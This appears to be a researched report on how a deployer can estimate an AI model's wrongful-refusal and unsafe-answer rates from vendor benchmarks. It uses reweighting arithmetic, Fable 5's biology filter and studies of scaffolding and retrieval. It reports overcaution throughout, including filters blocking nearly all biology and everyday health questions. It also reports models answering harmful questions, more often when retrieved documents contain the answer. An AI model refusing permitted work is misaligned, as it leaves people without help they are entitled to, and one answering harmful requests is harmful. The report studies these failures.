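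These corrections can be large. *Using Fine-Tuned LLMs to Identify Indicators of Vulnerability* (2026) used a model to look for signs of vulnerability in 2,977 UK police incident logs. Human review of a sample lowered the estimated share of cases in the "uncertain" category from 17.3% to 5.7%. The model had flagged cases too readily, as one would expect from a classifier told not to miss anyone at risk.

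### How much workloads differ

An organization should measure its own mix of tasks if it can, because the mix varies widely across published usage studies. Programming accounted for 4.2% of ChatGPT messages in a 2025 study, according to United Nations University, and 5.1% of conversations among light users of Bing Copilot in 2024, in Hicke and Tomlinson's data. The Decoder, a technology news site, reports 35% for Claude in a sample from February 2026. The researchers defined and counted programming in different ways, but that is unlikely to explain a gap this large. Method still affects the results, though. When Anthropic sorted conversations in its chat and Cowork products by what Claude produced, code and technical work made up about a sixth.

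Figures for the general public may also be a poor guide to how a business uses AI. OpenAI's Signals data cover only individual accounts, and *Signals individual data* (OpenAI, 2026) warns that they probably underrepresent business and technical uses. Firms also differ widely in what they use ChatGPT for and how broadly they use it, according to *How Organizations Use AI* (Chatterji, Holtz and colleagues, 2026), which linked ChatGPT Enterprise accounts to company records and included more than 1,500 organizations in one part of its analysis.

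The mix of health requests depends on the device. Microsoft AI's *Health Check* reports that on mobile, Copilot users asked about symptoms and managing conditions at twice the desktop rate, and conversations about emotional wellbeing were 75% more common. If the insurer moved its assistant from the website into a phone app, the share of distress requests could rise even if its membership stayed the same.

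The mix of tasks also changes over time. *How People Use ChatGPT* (Chatterji, Cunningham and colleagues, 2025) found that messages unrelated to work grew from 53% to more than 70% of ChatGPT use. On Bing Copilot, simple factual lookups fell from 62.4% to 49.2% of tasks over six months of 2024. Hicke and Tomlinson attributed such shifts mainly to new users with different habits, since individual users changed little.

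### Estimating the mix before launch

An organization with no logs can start with a pilot, which should include ordinary customers as well as enthusiasts. On Bing Copilot, frequent users asked more about programming and professional writing than occasional users did, and this difference was present from the start. A pilot limited to an insurer's most eager members could therefore give a misleading picture of the mix of requests, however long it ran.

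The insurer can fill some gaps with its call-center records and website searches, which would show what members ask about, though people may tell a chatbot things they would not tell a clerk. Outside studies are more useful for choosing categories than for estimating their shares. OpenAI counted 1.6 to 1.9 million questions a week about health insurance, including comparisons of plans, claims and billing, according to Axios' *40 million people turn to ChatGPT for health care* (2026). In *How people use Copilot for Health*, Costa-Gomes, Way and colleagues (2026) analyzed more than 500,000 health conversations and found that nearly one in five involved personal symptoms or conditions. That figure describes health conversations on a general assistant, so the insurer could not apply it to its own traffic.

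Public chat collections are the weakest source for estimating the share of a workload in each category, though they can replace private logs as a source of realistic test prompts. Creative writing made up 21.6% of conversations among light users of WildChat and 3.5% among light users of Bing Copilot. WildChat also contains many automated prompts that follow a template. *ShareChat* (2025) covers five chatbots very unevenly. One of its analyses includes 101,989 conversations from ChatGPT and only 946 from Claude.

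If the insurer has to rely on expert judgment, it should ask for ranges. Suppose its staff expect health to make up 10% to 25% of requests and distress 0.5% to 3%, with the rest administrative. At the vendor's rates, this implies between 225 and 650 wrongful refusals per 100,000 requests. The health range accounts for 300 of the difference and the distress range accounts for 125, so a better estimate of the health share would narrow the forecast most.

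## Reweighting published results to your own mix of requests

Once the insurer knows what share of its requests is of each kind, it can recalculate the published figure using those shares instead of the vendor's. The calculation is short, but it is harder to judge how far to trust the result, because the vendor ran the fewest tests on the kind of request the insurer receives most.

### The insurer's estimate

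As before, *w* is a category's share of the workload and *p* is the rate the vendor measured in it. The reweighted estimate is the sum of *w* × *p* over the categories:

0.82 × 0% + 0.17 × 2% + 0.01 × 5% = 0.39%

That is 390 wrongly refused requests a month; at the published rate of 3.6%, it would be 3,600. If the category rates hold on the insurer's website, the published figure is about nine times too high, because most of the vendor's prompts were about distress. Yu and colleagues propose treating benchmark failure rates as lower bounds on the risk in deployment and adding a safety margin, as engineers do, but this would mislead the insurer.

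The vendor's results in each category are a separate sample, so their variances add up, each multiplied by the square of the category's share. With *n* for the number of test prompts in a category,

variance = sum of *w*² × *p*(1 − *p*) / *n*

Health contributes 0.17² × 0.02 × 0.98 / 300, or about 0.0000019. Distress contributes less than a hundredth of that. The standard error is the square root of the total, about 0.14 percentage points, which gives a 95% interval from 0.12% to 0.66%.

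This interval is far too narrow because the formula treats the measured refusal rate of 0% for administrative requests as certain. These requests make up 82% of the workload but add nothing to the variance. The vendor tested only 100 administrative prompts. If the true refusal rate were 3%, a test of that size would still produce no refusals about one time in 20, so the result cannot rule out a rate near 3%. At that rate, administrative requests would add about 2.4 points to the estimate, bringing the total to 2.8%, or about 2,800 refusals a month. The insurer would need a much larger phone team to handle that many than it would for 390.

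How much a single refusal in the vendor's test would change the insurer's estimate depends on the prompt's weight. That weight is the prompt category's share of the workload divided by the category's share of the test.

| Category | Share of test | Share of workload | Weight | Effect of one more refusal on the estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Administrative | 10% | 82% | 8.2 | 0.82 points |
| Health | 30% | 17% | 0.57 | 0.057 points |
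| Personal distress | 60% | 1% | 0.017 | 0.0017 points |

If the model had refused one of the 100 administrative prompts, the estimate would have been 1.21%, about three times as high. One more refusal among the 600 distress prompts would not have visibly changed it.

The effective sample size expresses this imbalance as a single number. It is the square of the sum of the weights, divided by the sum of their squares:

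1,000² / (100 × 8.2² + 300 × 0.57² + 600 × 0.017²) ≈ 147

If the model refused at the same rate in every category, the reweighted estimate from all 1,000 prompts would be about as precise as a simple average of 147 results drawn from the insurer's own mix. The effective sample size depends only on the weights, so a deployer can calculate it before seeing any results and use it to compare vendors' tests. It doesn't account for differences in refusal rates between categories, so it is better as a warning than as a basis for an interval.

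A test of 1,000 prompts in the insurer's own proportions would have 820 administrative prompts, 170 about health and 10 about distress. Its effective sample size would be 1,000, and if the model refused none of the 820, administrative requests could add only about 0.3 points. Yu and colleagues suggest that benchmarks could sample prompts in proportion to how common they are in real use, which would make overall scores easier to interpret. However, the insurer would learn almost nothing from ten distress prompts about the members for whom a refusal could matter most. A vendor also has many customers with different mixes. They would probably be better served by separate results for each category, with at least a few hundred prompts in each, than by any one mix.

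The insurer's shares are estimates too. If it sampled *m* requests independently and labeled them correctly, the shares would add this much to the variance:

(sum of *w* × *p*² − estimate²) / *m*

With 2,000 sampled requests, this comes to a standard error of about 0.02 points, which is small next to the 0.14 from the vendor's test. A larger sample of traffic would therefore hardly improve the estimate, but testing more administrative prompts would. About 2,500 of them without a refusal would reduce the possible addition from 2.4 points to 0.1, and the insurer may have to run and grade those itself.

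### Reweighting unsafe answers

The same arithmetic works for unsafe answers. Yu and colleagues estimated exposure to them for 20 older models, using the frequency of each category in WildChat. Claude 3 Haiku failed to refuse 19.4% of prompts for sexual content and 15.2% of prompts about violence and extremism. These rates are similar, but sexual content was about 7.5 times as common in the real chats. The estimated exposure was therefore about 1,150 unsafe answers per 100,000 queries for sexual content and 120 for violence and extremism.

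Yu and colleagues' claim that the adjustment preserves the ranking of models holds within a category, where the adjustment multiplies every model's failure rate by the same number, but the ranking on the total can change. In their figures, Claude 3 Opus refused more prompts than the small Llama 3 8B for self-harm, hate and violence, but only 68.8% for sexual content, against Llama's 80.2%. Across all four categories, Opus has about 2,000 failures per 100,000 queries and Llama about 1,370. Without sexual content, Opus has fewer failures than Llama, about 150 against 190. Which model is the better choice can therefore depend on whether a company's users ask for sexual content.

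The paper warns that WildChat has sampling bias and presents the numbers as an illustration, not as precise estimates of risk. It does not compare them with a count of unsafe answers in real chats. The example shows that reweighting can change a comparison between models, but not that the new figures are more accurate.

### Weights for single prompts

With category weights, every health prompt in the vendor's test gets the same weight, 0.57. That may be too crude if the vendor asked mostly about drug doses and the insurer's members ask mostly about referrals. A finer method weights each test prompt by how common similar requests are in the workload relative to the test. The statistician Hidetoshi Shimodaira described this idea in 2000 for fitting models under covariate shift, where the mix of inputs changes but the relation between input and outcome does not.

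Write *w*(*x*) for the probability that a request drawn from the workload is *x*, *t*(*x*) for the same probability in the test, and *r*(*x*) for the chance that the model refuses it. Then

workload rate = sum of *w*(*x*) × *r*(*x*) = sum of *t*(*x*) × [*w*(*x*) / *t*(*x*)] × *r*(*x*)

The second step multiplies and divides by *t*(*x*), which turns an average over the workload into an average over the test. Each test result counts in proportion to *w*(*x*) / *t*(*x*), which statisticians call the density ratio or importance weight. The insurer's weight of 8.2 is this ratio when *x* records only the category.

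Nobody can count how often every possible prompt occurs, so the deployer has to estimate the ratio. A common way is to mix the test prompts with a sample of real requests and train a classifier to tell them apart. If the classifier gives a test prompt a probability *c* of having come from the workload, the prompt's weight is

*c* / (1 − *c*) × (number of test prompts / number of workload requests)

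With 1,000 test prompts and 10,000 requests, a test prompt with a *c* of 80% gets a weight of 4 × 0.1 = 0.4, and one with a *c* of 98% gets 4.9. Small errors in high probabilities cause large errors in the weights, so the probabilities need to be well calibrated. Each probability should also come from a classifier that was not trained on that prompt, since a classifier can memorize which prompts came from the test.

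The classifier may also pick up differences unrelated to refusals. Vendors' prompts usually have tidy spelling, while members type on their phones and make more mistakes. A classifier that relies on spelling would give large weights to the few untidy test prompts, whatever their topic, making the estimate noisier for no benefit. If the classifier can almost always tell the two sources apart, the test may contain too few prompts like those in the workload for any weighting to help.

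Normalizing the weights means dividing the weighted sum of the results by the sum of the weights instead of by the number of prompts. This keeps the estimate between 0% and 100% and cancels any error in the overall scale of the weights. It also introduces a slight bias, which shrinks as the number of prompts grows.

The second adjustment is clipping, which caps the largest weights so that a few prompts cannot decide the result. It lowers the variance but pulls the estimate back toward the vendor's mix. If the insurer capped its weights at 3 and normalized them, administrative requests would count for 62.5% of the estimate instead of 82%. The effective sample size would rise from 147 to 231, while the estimate would go from 0.39% to

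(170 × 2% + 10 × 5%) / 480 = 0.81%

Here the clipped weights sum to 480, of which 170 comes from health prompts and 10 from distress prompts. The bias of 0.42 points is larger than the original estimate. A deployer that clips weights should report the result with and without clipping, to show how much the estimate depends on the cap.

### What the method assumes

Reweighting requires that every kind of request in the workload also appears in the test. If the vendor tested no Spanish prompts, there is no Spanish result to weight, and the estimate will omit Spanish requests without any warning. Reweighting also requires that the model's rate for each kind of request be the same on the insurer's website as it was in the test.

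Making one of these assumptions more plausible tends to make the other less so. If *x* is the complete input, word for word, and the configuration is the same, the model's chance of refusing *x* is the same wherever *x* comes from. But hardly any member's message appears word for word in a vendor's test, so the first assumption fails. Describing requests more loosely, by category or general meaning, makes matches easier to find, but the matched requests may differ in ways that affect refusals. Refusal rates can vary a good deal even within a category.

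The second assumption can fail when the configuration differs, even if the prompts are identical. *Door-in-the-Face Requests and Refusal Behaviour in Large Language Models* (2026) reports results for Claude Opus 5 on OR-Bench-Hard, the harder part of the wrongful-refusal benchmark. The provider's filter blocked 17.4% of the prompts and the model refused another 6.2%, so the filter accounted for nearly three-quarters of the combined 23.6%. Even if a deployer with a different filter reweighted that combined figure correctly, the resulting estimate could still be wrong.

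### Ranges when results are missing

Vendors often leave out some of the results that reweighting needs. A deployer can handle these gaps with an approach that the economist Charles Manski developed for missing data. The deployer first calculates the range of estimates that the known results allow with no assumption about the missing ones, then calculates how much each added assumption narrows that range.

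If the vendor omitted its health results, the refusal rate for health could be anything from 0% to 100%. The insurer's overall rate would lie between

0.82 × 0% + 0.17 × 0% + 0.01 × 5% = 0.05%

and

0.82 × 0% + 0.17 × 100% + 0.01 × 5% = 17.05%

The range is 17 points wide because health makes up 17% of the requests. Each missing category widens the range by its share of the workload, so a deployer can see which omissions matter.

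A vendor might instead publish only the total of 3.6% and the mix of its test. The insurer would then know that the model refused 36 of the 1,000 prompts, but not which ones. If all 36 were about distress, the model refused 6% of the distress prompts, and the insurer's rate would be 0.01 × 6% = 0.06%. If all 36 were administrative, the model refused 36% of the administrative prompts, and the insurer's rate would be 0.82 × 36% = 29.5%. Any other split gives a rate between these two.

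Ranges like these are too wide to plan with, but modest assumptions can narrow them considerably. The most natural assumption for the insurer is that the model refuses more often as the subject becomes more sensitive.

| What the vendor publishes | Range with no further assumption | Added assumption | Narrower range |
|---|---|---|---|
| All results except health | 0.05% to 17.05% | The health rate is at most the distress rate | 0.05% to 0.90% |
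| All results except administrative | 0.39% to 82.39% | The administrative rate is at most the health rate | 0.39% to 2.03% |
| Only the total and the test mix | 0.06% to 29.5% | The rates rise from administrative to health to distress | 0.06% to 3.6% |

The second row is probably the most realistic, since safety tests concentrate on sensitive subjects and may include no ordinary business requests. Under the third row's assumption, the insurer's refusal rate is at most the published 3.6%, and it would be that high only if the model refused all three kinds of request equally often.

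The assumption is plausible but could be wrong, since an oversensitive model might refuse a member who asks how to terminate a husband's cover. The insurer should therefore report both ranges and name the assumption behind the narrower one. The ranges also leave out sampling error, so the true uncertainty is larger. If the vendor also withheld the mix of its test, the upper end of the last range would rise from 29.5% to about 99%, because the 3.6% could then come from a few administrative and health prompts that the model refused every time.

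### How well reweighting has predicted results

Two recent papers develop importance weighting for language models, and neither tested it on safety or refusal data. In *Importance Sampling is All You Need*, Shi, Jiang and colleagues (2025) tried to predict a model's score on one set of programming tasks from its results on another. They used four CodeLlama models and two sets, of 1,140 and 992 tasks, and predicted each set from the other. Their method converts every prompt into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents its content, and fits a separate density model to each set's embeddings. A prompt's weight is the ratio of its densities under the two models. The method clips the weights at the 90th percentile and normalizes them. Its predictions of a code-quality score, on a scale of 0 to 100, were off by 1.1 points on average.

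The result is less impressive than it looks because the scores on the two sets were already close. Predicting each set from the other without weights, by assuming that a model scores the same on both, would give errors of equal size and opposite sign. Several of the paper's comparison methods show this pattern, with an average error of about 1.7 points, so they were probably doing little more than carrying the score over. Weighting therefore seems to have reduced the error by about 0.6 points. The insurer's mix is much further from its vendor's, and an error of 1.1 points would be nearly three times its estimate of 0.39%.

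The method was also sensitive to its settings. When Shi and colleagues replaced their density model with two versions of a simpler one, the average errors rose to 29 and 33 points. When they cut both sets to 100 prompts, some errors reached 17 points. They chose the 90th percentile for clipping after comparing several cut-offs on the same benchmarks, and other cut-offs gave errors of up to 5.3 points. A deployer cannot choose a cut-off that way because it does not know the right answer in advance.

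Zhang, Lyu and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional Evaluation of Language Models with Cheap Auxiliary Signals*, address a different shortage. Reliable labels are expensive, while automatic signals, such as the scores of a model acting as grader, are cheap enough to collect for every response. Their method for a deployment-weighted score uses reliable labels on a random subset and corrects it with the cheap signals:

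score = *Y* − *b* × (*S*₁ − *S*₂)

Here *Y* is the average of the reliable labels, *S*₁ is the average of the cheap signal on the same subset, and *S*₂ is its average on the whole test, all computed with the deployment weights. If people find refusals in 5% of a subset, while an automatic grader finds 6% there and 4% on the whole test, the subset evidently contains too many refusals. With a *b* of 0.9, the corrected estimate is 5% − 0.9 × (6% − 4%) = 3.2%. The automatic grader need not be accurate, since a constant bias would affect both of its averages and cancel out. The method sets *b* according to how well the signal tracks the reliable labels, so a useless signal gets a *b* near zero.

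The paper tested the basic method on eight benchmarks and three models, using 50 to 200 reliable labels for each 500-item benchmark. On average, the method's squared error was 5.5 times smaller than that of estimates from the labels alone. These experiments estimated how performance varied with features such as difficulty or question length. They did not test the deployment-weighted version, which the paper presents only in theory, and the proof for that version assumes the density ratio is known. The benchmarks covered subjects such as mathematics, science and common sense. The closest to safety was TruthfulQA, which tests whether models repeat popular falsehoods.

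The insurer would gain little from this method even if it worked as the theory predicts. Zhang and colleagues note that the calculation squares the deployment weights, so an administrative prompt with a weight of 8.2 counts about 67 times as much as a prompt with a weight of 1. The method reduces the number of responses that people must label, but the insurer's problem is that the vendor ran only 100 administrative prompts.

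### Predicting refusals from the prompts themselves

A more ambitious approach would skip the weights and predict, for each request in the workload, whether the model will refuse it. Item response theory, which psychologists developed for human exams, looks suited to this. Its usual form gives the chance of a good response as

1 / (1 + e^(−*a*(*θ* − *b*)))

where *θ* is the model's level of some trait, *b* is the difficulty of the prompt and *a* is how sharply the prompt separates strong models from weak ones. (This *b* has nothing to do with the one in the previous formula.) When *θ* equals *b*, the chance is 50%.

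Fonseca Rivera, Shah and colleagues (2026), in *Item Response Theory for AI Safety*, fitted item response theory to eight safety benchmarks and 192 models. On OR-Bench-Hard and two benchmarks of harmful prompts, about ten well-chosen prompts were enough to estimate a new model's full score, with 18 to 34% less error than ten random ones. Spagliardi, Silva and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Safety Benchmarking via Item Response Theory*, reproduced most of the ranking of ten held-out models with only six of one benchmark's 5,694 prompts (a correlation of 0.91).

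Both papers predict how a new model will do on old prompts, but the insurer needs to predict how an old model will do on new prompts. A prompt's difficulty score is calculated from many models' responses to it, so a member's message has no score until many models have answered it. Spagliardi and colleagues add that the scores depend on which models took part. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues caution that a short test can reproduce a benchmark's score without showing that the benchmark predicts safety in deployment.

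Predicting results on new prompts requires estimating difficulty from the prompt itself. Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues (2025), in *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power*, had a language model rate 16,108 test questions on 18 scales, such as logical reasoning and various kinds of knowledge. They measured the abilities of 15 models on the same scales. If a question demands level 4 on a scale where a model reaches only level 2, the model will probably fail. Predictors trained on these ratings did better on new questions than predictors that used embeddings, especially on questions from unfamiliar tasks.

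However, these scales measure what a model can do, and wrongful refusals usually don't come from a lack of ability. The older Llama model that refused to kill a Python process was presumably able to do it. Zhou and colleagues mention tendencies that affect safety, but only as a possible extension.

*Capabilities Ain't All You Need* (Romero-Alvarado, Martínez-Plumed and colleagues, 2026) extended the approach to such tendencies. It gives each question a lower and an upper limit, and a response is likely to succeed if the AI model's tendency lies between them. This suits traits like risk aversion, where both too much and too little cause mistakes. Estimates from one benchmark predicted behavior on other tasks. But the paper covered only four tendencies: a preference for red or blue, risk aversion, introversion and answering beyond one's knowledge. The last is the closest to refusal, since a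 cautious model declines to answer, but it does so because it lacks information, not because the request looks harmful.

Romero, Li and colleagues (2026) have since published rating scales for 28 tendencies in *A Battery for AI Propensity Measurement*, but none covers refusal of harmful or sensitive requests. Their results also show that such ratings are rough. A language model rated 8,374 questions on a seven-level scale without seeing the two limits each question was written to have. It matched both limits exactly for 30.5% of the questions and came within one level on both for 83.2%. An insurer could write a similar scale for how dangerous a request appears, but would have to test whether it predicts refusals.

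*Do Language Models Know When They'll Refuse?* (2026) tests whether models can predict their own refusals. A model sees a request and predicts whether it would refuse, then receives the same request in a fresh conversation. The test uses 300 requests on ten sensitive topics, from clearly safe to clearly harmful, each with two paraphrases. Asking for a prediction has little advantage for a deployer, because it takes about as much effort as sending the request and reading the answer.

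## Testing whether behavior within a category carries over

Reweighting cannot correct for a change within a category, when the same kind of request gets a different response in the new setting. Suppose the insurer adds a filter to block dangerous medical questions, and its assistant now refuses 20% of legitimate health questions, compared with 2% in the vendor's test. The insurer's true rate is

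0.82 × 0% + 0.17 × 20% + 0.01 × 5% = 3.45%

That is 3,450 wrongly refused requests a month, almost nine times the reweighted estimate of 390. The insurer had good reason to discard the published 3.6%, which is nearly right only because two errors almost cancel. The difference in mix makes it 3.21 points too high, and the filter makes it 3.06 points too low. If the insurer compared only the totals, it might conclude that the vendor's test suited its workload, but the agreement would disappear as soon as the filter or the mix changed.

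### The Fable 5 biology filter

In June 2026, Anthropic released one model in two forms, Mythos 5 for a small group of vetted partners and Fable 5 for general use. Fable 5 came with classifiers, separate AI systems that screen requests about subjects such as cybersecurity, biology and chemistry. When a classifier flagged a request, an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, could answer it instead.

The system card reported wrongful refusal rates for Fable 5 of 0.01% through the API and 0.49% on claude.ai. Anthropic ran these tests with the classifiers and the fallback active, so a deployer could reasonably have concluded that these safeguards rarely interfered with legitimate requests. Two months later, Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) explained that the company had deliberately launched the model with almost all biology queries blocked.

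According to the card, Mythos 5 refused 0.03% of the same benign prompts through the API when tested without these safeguards, so adding a filter that blocked almost all biology queries made no visible difference to the measured rate. The test set covers 16 policy areas, so perhaps few of the prompts were about ordinary biology. The fallback may also have hidden some blocks, because the test would probably not have counted a refusal if Opus 4.8 answered a flagged prompt.

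At launch, Anthropic said that the safeguards triggered in less than 5% of sessions on average, and that most requests about biology and chemistry would fall back to Opus 4.8. If biology came up in 3% of sessions and every one of them fell back, the average could still be below 5%. But a company that used the model only for biology could see a fallback in nearly every session.

*Claude's Benchmark Problems*, an article from DeepLearning.AI, reports that the filter led Fable 5 to refuse nearly 100% of biology and cybersecurity questions in tests by Vals AI, a company that benchmarks models. Vals AI's own note, *Claude Fable 5* (2026), says only that refusals were frequent, especially on those subjects. On GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, the combined score was 93.18% when Opus 4.8 answered the questions Fable 5 refused, and 55.56% when refusals counted as failures.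 Correct answers from Opus 4.8 therefore made up about 38 points of the higher score. If Opus 4.8 was right about 93% of the time, Fable 5 must have refused around 40% of the questions. Counting refusals as failures lowered the score on Vals AI's overall index by only 0.22 points.

*Fable 5 Safety-Classifier False-Positive Measurement*, a small pseudonymous study, found that the filter blocked questions in some academic subjects much more often than in others. The study gave Fable 5 and Opus 4.8 the same 120 multiple-choice questions, 15 from each of eight subjects. Opus 4.8 answered all of them, while the filter on Fable 5 blocked 43. The blocked questions included all 15 on high-school biology (including one about natural selection in giraffes), 11 on virology, 9 on college chemistry and 8 on college medicine, but none of the 45 on mathematics, philosophy and econometrics. With so few questions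 per subject, the difference between high-school biology and virology could be chance, but the difference between biology and mathematics is too large to be chance.

The filter also blocked none of the 15 questions on computer security, which seems to conflict with Vals AI's experience. The study suggests that the cybersecurity classifier may react to code and practical tasks more than to textbook concepts. If so, "cybersecurity" is too broad a category to have one refusal rate. A company that tests software for weaknesses would have seen many more blocks than one that quizzes its staff on safe passwords.

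The effect of a block depends on how the deployer connects to the model. As with Fable 5.2, API customers had to set up the fallback to a weaker model themselves. Without it, a flagged request got a refusal with a stated reason. The same health question could therefore get a weaker model's answer in one product and no answer in another. A deployer should count these outcomes separately, since a fallback may be adequate for explaining a bill but not for work that needs the stronger model.

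### What the August revision implies

In August, Anthropic retrained its biology classifier with rewritten rules. In its tests, biology-related fallbacks fell by about 85% across its products. Anthropic expected users to notice the improvement on everyday questions, such as those about lab results and symptoms. That suggests the original classifier was flagging the kind of question a health insurer's members ask.

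An 85% reduction in biology fallbacks does not mean an 85% reduction in all fallbacks. Write *s* for biology's share of a product's fallbacks before the revision. If nothing else changed,

fall in all fallbacks = 85% × *s*

so *s* is the fall in all fallbacks divided by 85%. Suppose all fallbacks fell by 67% on a consumer chat app and by 7% on an API used mostly for programming. Biology would have accounted for 67 / 85 = 79% of fallbacks on the app and 7 / 85 = 8% on the API. The same revision would have removed most of the app's fallbacks and hardly any of the API's.

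This calculation assumes that users asked for the same things before and after the revision, that the other classifiers did not change, and that biology fallbacks fell by 85% on each product. The last assumption is the most doubtful, because the revision was meant to help with health and education questions, while professional research in areas such as virology and drug development still triggered the filter. If the API had more professional users and its biology fallbacks fell by only 40%, biology's original share there would have been about 18% rather than 8%.

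The problem continued with the next model, but only in some subjects. Vals AI's *Claude Fable 5.1* (2026) reports that weaker models helped with 195 of 262 tasks on SRE Bench, a test of software operations. Counting those tasks as failures cut the score from 22.90% to 10.69%. On Legal Research Bench, the same change lowered the score by less than one point. LatchBio, which makes software for biologists, found that Fable 5.1 refused all of its long biology tasks, and that refusals clustered in certain kinds of task.

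| Where the filter was active | Model | How often it intervened |
|---|---|---|
| Average user sessions, reported by Anthropic | Fable 5 | Under 5% of sessions |
| Artificial Analysis' Intelligence Index | Fable 5 | About 8% of tasks |
| Agents' Last Exam, a test of long tasks | Fable 5 | About 35% of tasks |
| 120 academic questions | Fable 5 | 36% of questions |
| Terminal-Bench 2.1 | Fable 5.1 | 9% of tasks |
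| SRE Bench | Fable 5.1 | 74% of tasks |

Much of this variation comes from differences in the mix of requests, so finer categories would help. But reweighting the card's near-zero rates could not have produced a figure like 36% or 74%, so a deployer had to send its own kind of request through the filter to discover such a rate.

### Answer format and agent structure

Many products place the model inside a scaffold, software that gives it tools, has it check its work or divides a task into parts. *Safety Under Scaffolding* (Gringras, 2026) tested whether a scaffold changes a model's safety scores. The study put largely the same questions to six models, including Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.2, both directly and through three scaffolds. It scored 60,112 responses on four benchmarks, which covered social bias, truthfulness, sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear) and refusals.

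| Setup | How it works | Responses scored as safe | Change from direct use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct | One call to the model | 75.9% | |
| ReAct | The model reasons in steps and can use simple tools | 75.1% | −0.8 points |
| Multi-agent | A second copy of the model criticizes the draft, and the first may revise it | 75.0% | −0.8 points |
| Map-reduce | The model splits the task into parts, answers each separately and combines the answers | 68.6% | −7.3 points |

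Gringras had decided in advance to treat changes within 2 points as equivalent. On average, ReAct and multi-agent passed that test and map-reduce did not. The result for refusals is the most relevant to the insurer. Gringras expected the critic to make models refuse more harmless prompts, but wrongful refusals rose only from 30.9% to 32.0%, a difference that could be chance. (The rates are high because most of the harmless prompts came from the hard part of OR-Bench.)

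The decline under map-reduce may be due more to the test than to the models. Three of the four benchmarks used multiple-choice questions, and splitting a question usually removed the answer options from its parts. In a separate experiment with five models, Gringras asked matched questions with and without options. Without options, the share of responses scored as safe rose from 33.7% to 53.3% on sycophancy and from 94.3% to 99.2% on bias. The two formats also needed different scoring methods, so these gaps do not show that removing the options made the models safer. When a scaffold gave the whole question to three workers and combined their answers, the results barely changed. With multiple-choice questions, 772 of 1,100 responses passed both with and without the scaffold. With open-ended questions, 837 passed with it and 843 without.

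This suggests that a scaffold is less of a concern for deployers if it passes the whole request to the model. A scaffold that splits requests up needs its own test. If an insurer's software turned "how many of these can I take, I want it to be over" into a lookup of the maximum dose, the model answering the lookup would not receive the words that signal distress.

Averages across six models can also hide large changes in one of them, and a deployer usually runs only one model. On the sycophancy questions, map-reduce lowered Opus 4.6's score by 16.8 points and raised the score of Llama 4, an open-weight model from Meta, by 18.8. Even with the multi-agent scaffold, the change in the overall score ranged from −3.9 points for GPT-5.2 and Mistral Large 2 to +3.8 for Llama 4.

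The choice of benchmark explained 15.1% of the variation in outcomes, compared with 0.5% for the choice of scaffold. This gives reweighting some support because it suggests that the kind of question usually matters more than the scaffold. However, each benchmark defined a safe response differently, which weakens the evidence. The study also left out document retrieval and most of the other components of a commercial product.

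### Retrieved documents

The insurer's assistant would probably search policy documents and add the relevant passages to the prompt, which is called retrieval-augmented generation (RAG). This can make a model less safe even when the documents themselves are safe. *RAG LLMs are Not Safer* (2025) found that Llama-3-8B gave unsafe responses 0.3% of the time without retrieval and 7.9% of the time when it had retrieved only safe documents.

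*RAG-Safety-Bench* (Indira Saravanan and Fraser, 2026) looked more closely at which documents cause the problem. The researchers put 346 harmful questions to five open-weight models under four conditions: with no documents, with Wikipedia articles that included the answer, with articles on the same topic that did not include it, and with unrelated harmless articles. They chose the articles themselves, so the quality of a search engine could not affect the results. The table shows how often each model answered the harmful questions correctly.

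| Model | No documents | Answer included | Same topic, no answer | Unrelated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-12B | 25.7% | 74.9% | 8.7% | 2.0% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 6.4% | 41.3% | 4.3% | 0.3% |
| Ministral-3-8B | 26.0% | 90.7% | 18.8% | 0.9% |
| Phi-4-14B | 10.4% | 41.0% | 12.7% | 3.2% |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 15.9% | 82.9% | 17.3% | 2.3% |

A correct answer is not always unsafe, so the researchers also had three automated graders judge harm, and counted a response as unsafe if at least two found it harmful. By this measure too, every model gave unsafe responses most often when the documents included the answer and least often when they were unrelated. Documents on the same topic without the answer left the unsafe rate about the same or lower for three models, but raised it slightly for Phi and clearly for Qwen.

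The two studies seem to disagree about harmless documents, perhaps partly because a document can be harmless to read and still answer a harmful question, as an encyclopedia article on explosives might. If some of the retrieved documents in *RAG LLMs are Not Safer* were like this, its "safe" group would have mixed two conditions that Indira Saravanan and Fraser kept apart. The studies also used different models.

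For the insurer, the content of the documents matters more than the fact that the assistant retrieves them. A guide to claims forms is unlikely to help anyone do harm, but a drug list with maximum doses could answer a question about overdosing. The published rate for self-harm may therefore be too low for an assistant that can search such a list. The insurer could test this by pairing its harmful test prompts with the most sensitive passages in its library.

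Published rankings carried over only partly. Phi and Llama had the lowest rates of unsafe responses both without documents and when the answer was available, but Qwen fell from third to last. All five models are fairly small, and the researchers did not test commercial models because the questions would have broken the providers' terms of service.

Retrieval can also affect refusals. A model may decline because it is unwilling to help or because it cannot find the answer in the documents, and Indira Saravanan and Fraser argue that only unwillingness should count as safety. The distinction also matters for legitimate requests, because a better search would fix a missing document but not an overcautious model. According to *Claude Debuts Another Opus*, the cybersecurity checks on Claude Opus 5 cover everything the model reads, including files and search results, and any of it can trigger a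 fallback. A member's harmless question about a failed login could therefore set off these checks if the search returned a technical report on a recent hack.

### Who asks, in which language and for how long

Gringras cites IatroBench, a benchmark in which all five models it could test gave less information when the same clinical case came from a patient than when it came from a physician. If a vendor wrote its health prompts in a clinician's voice, its wrongful refusal rate may understate the rate the insurer would see, because the insurer's members are patients. A test that counts only outright refusals could miss this gap.

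Refusal rates can also differ by language. A model that refused 1% of prompts in each of six languages and 8% in a seventh would have a combined rate of only 2%, if each language had the same number of prompts. The insurer can have a fluent speaker translate some of its English prompts into the Spanish its members use, then compare the model's responses to each pair. The translator should keep the tone and slang, because a formal translation may remove the ambiguity that caused the refusal.

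Conversation length can change behavior in either direction. Indira Saravanan and Fraser review earlier studies which found that models are more likely to answer harmful questions in long contexts, and that a model can drift from its usual assistant persona during a therapy-like conversation. But their own results with unrelated documents, which also lengthen the prompt, suggest that length alone does not make a model less safe. A longer conversation also gives the model more evidence of what the user wants. When a simulated user asked Anthropic's Mythos 5 for the parts of a covert influence campaign one at a time, the model refused the later requests because of what the earlier ones had put together. A deployer with long conversations should therefore test whole conversations, particularly in areas such as self-harm, where Fable 5.1's single-prompt and multi-turn results differed so much.

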